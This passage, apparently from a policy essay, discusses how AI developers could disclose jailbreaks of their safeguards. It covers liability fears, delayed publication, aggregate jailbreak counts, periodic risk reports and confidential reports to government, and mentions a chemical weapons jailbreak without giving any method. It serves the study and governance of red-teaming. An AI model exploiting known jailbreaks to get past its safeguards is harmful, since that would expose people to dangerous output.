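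Companies also lose sales and reputation by admitting failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers like to boast about withstanding outside testers, so acknowledging a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. The most careful company may look worst, because it hires better testers and finds more failures. The suspension of Fable 5 made disclosure riskier still by showing that a report of one jailbreak can lead to a model's removal from the market.

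Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits is one reason companies ignore vulnerability reports. The same fear could also keep weaknesses out of system cards. To win a negligence case, an injured person generally must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. If an employee called a jailbreak dangerous in an internal message and the company then went months without fixing it, that would be powerful evidence of such a failure.

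The pair cite SB 3444, an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, as evidence that companies take liability seriously. OpenAI testified for the bill in April 2026 and withdrew its support after a public backlash. Anthropic lobbied against it from the start, although the limit would presumably have protected Anthropic too. Its spokesperson called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

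OpenAI's testimony is good evidence that it worried about lawsuits over mass harm, but not evidence that it or any other company left a jailbreak out of a system card for that reason. Someone could also defend a limit on liability as encouraging openness, since a company that can't be sued over its records has less reason to avoid keeping them, though it also has less reason to fix the problems it records.

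A narrower law could limit the use of a company's records as evidence without excusing its conduct. American federal courts already exclude evidence of a repair made after an injury if the plaintiff offers it to prove negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. Lawmakers could give similar protection to a jailbreak report if the company investigates it and fixes the problem within a set time, but not if the company leaves it unanswered.

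Staying silent about a reported flaw also gives a developer little legal protection, because the researcher keeps a copy of the report and an automatic reply shows that it arrived. A court may consider what a careful company should have known, as well as what the developer wrote down. A developer that ignores the report while telling customers its safeguards are robust might face a claim for misleading them as well as one for negligence.

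### Delay, totals and confidential reports

Delaying publication largely addresses the concern about attackers. The developer would keep the chemical weapons jailbreak secret until it had a fix, then publish a general account without the method. A deadline would stop a company from citing an unfinished fix to stay silent forever. For jailbreaks that no one knows how to fix, the developer could publish less detail rather than nothing.

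Delaying disclosure does little to protect a company from embarrassment or lawsuits, because the company still has to admit the failure eventually. The aggregate figures that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would not have to identify individual jailbreaks. They would also include cases where an outside expert overturned a company's severity grade and the company's leaders rejected the new one. Regularly grading jailbreaks too low would then damage a company's reputation.

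Jailbreak counts are less embarrassing if every developer publishes them, but they need careful definitions. A company that pays 200 skilled people to attack its model will find more jailbreaks than one that pays nobody, so each company needs to report how much testing it did alongside its count. Companies must also agree on whether 50 variations of a technique count as one jailbreak or 50. If a model has had only one severe jailbreak, publishing a total of one conceals very little, so the developer may have to publish a total covering a longer period or wait until it has a fix.

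System cards are poorly suited to disclosing the known limits of safeguards because each describes a model at its launch. Regular risk reports would work better. One such report from Anthropic includes changes to the company's safeguards since the previous report, and evidence on how available highly effective universal jailbreaks are and how they are remedied. If every developer reported on these subjects at fixed intervals, readers could see whether old weaknesses remained.

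Confidential reports to government can contain the techniques and harmful answers that a public document can't. They would let officials check a company's severity grades and warn other developers, and companies could send them before a fix exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to let researchers make such reports too, so that officials don't have to rely on what the developer chooses to report.

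Confidential reporting to officials has drawbacks. A hospital that uses a model can't read the reports about that model's weaknesses, and officials who know about an unfixed jailbreak may find it awkward to criticise a company whose models their own departments use. Companies may also expect a report to be disclosed in a later lawsuit unless the law protects it. Officials could reduce the first problem by publishing how many reports they received from each company and how many of the weaknesses remained unfixed after 90 days.
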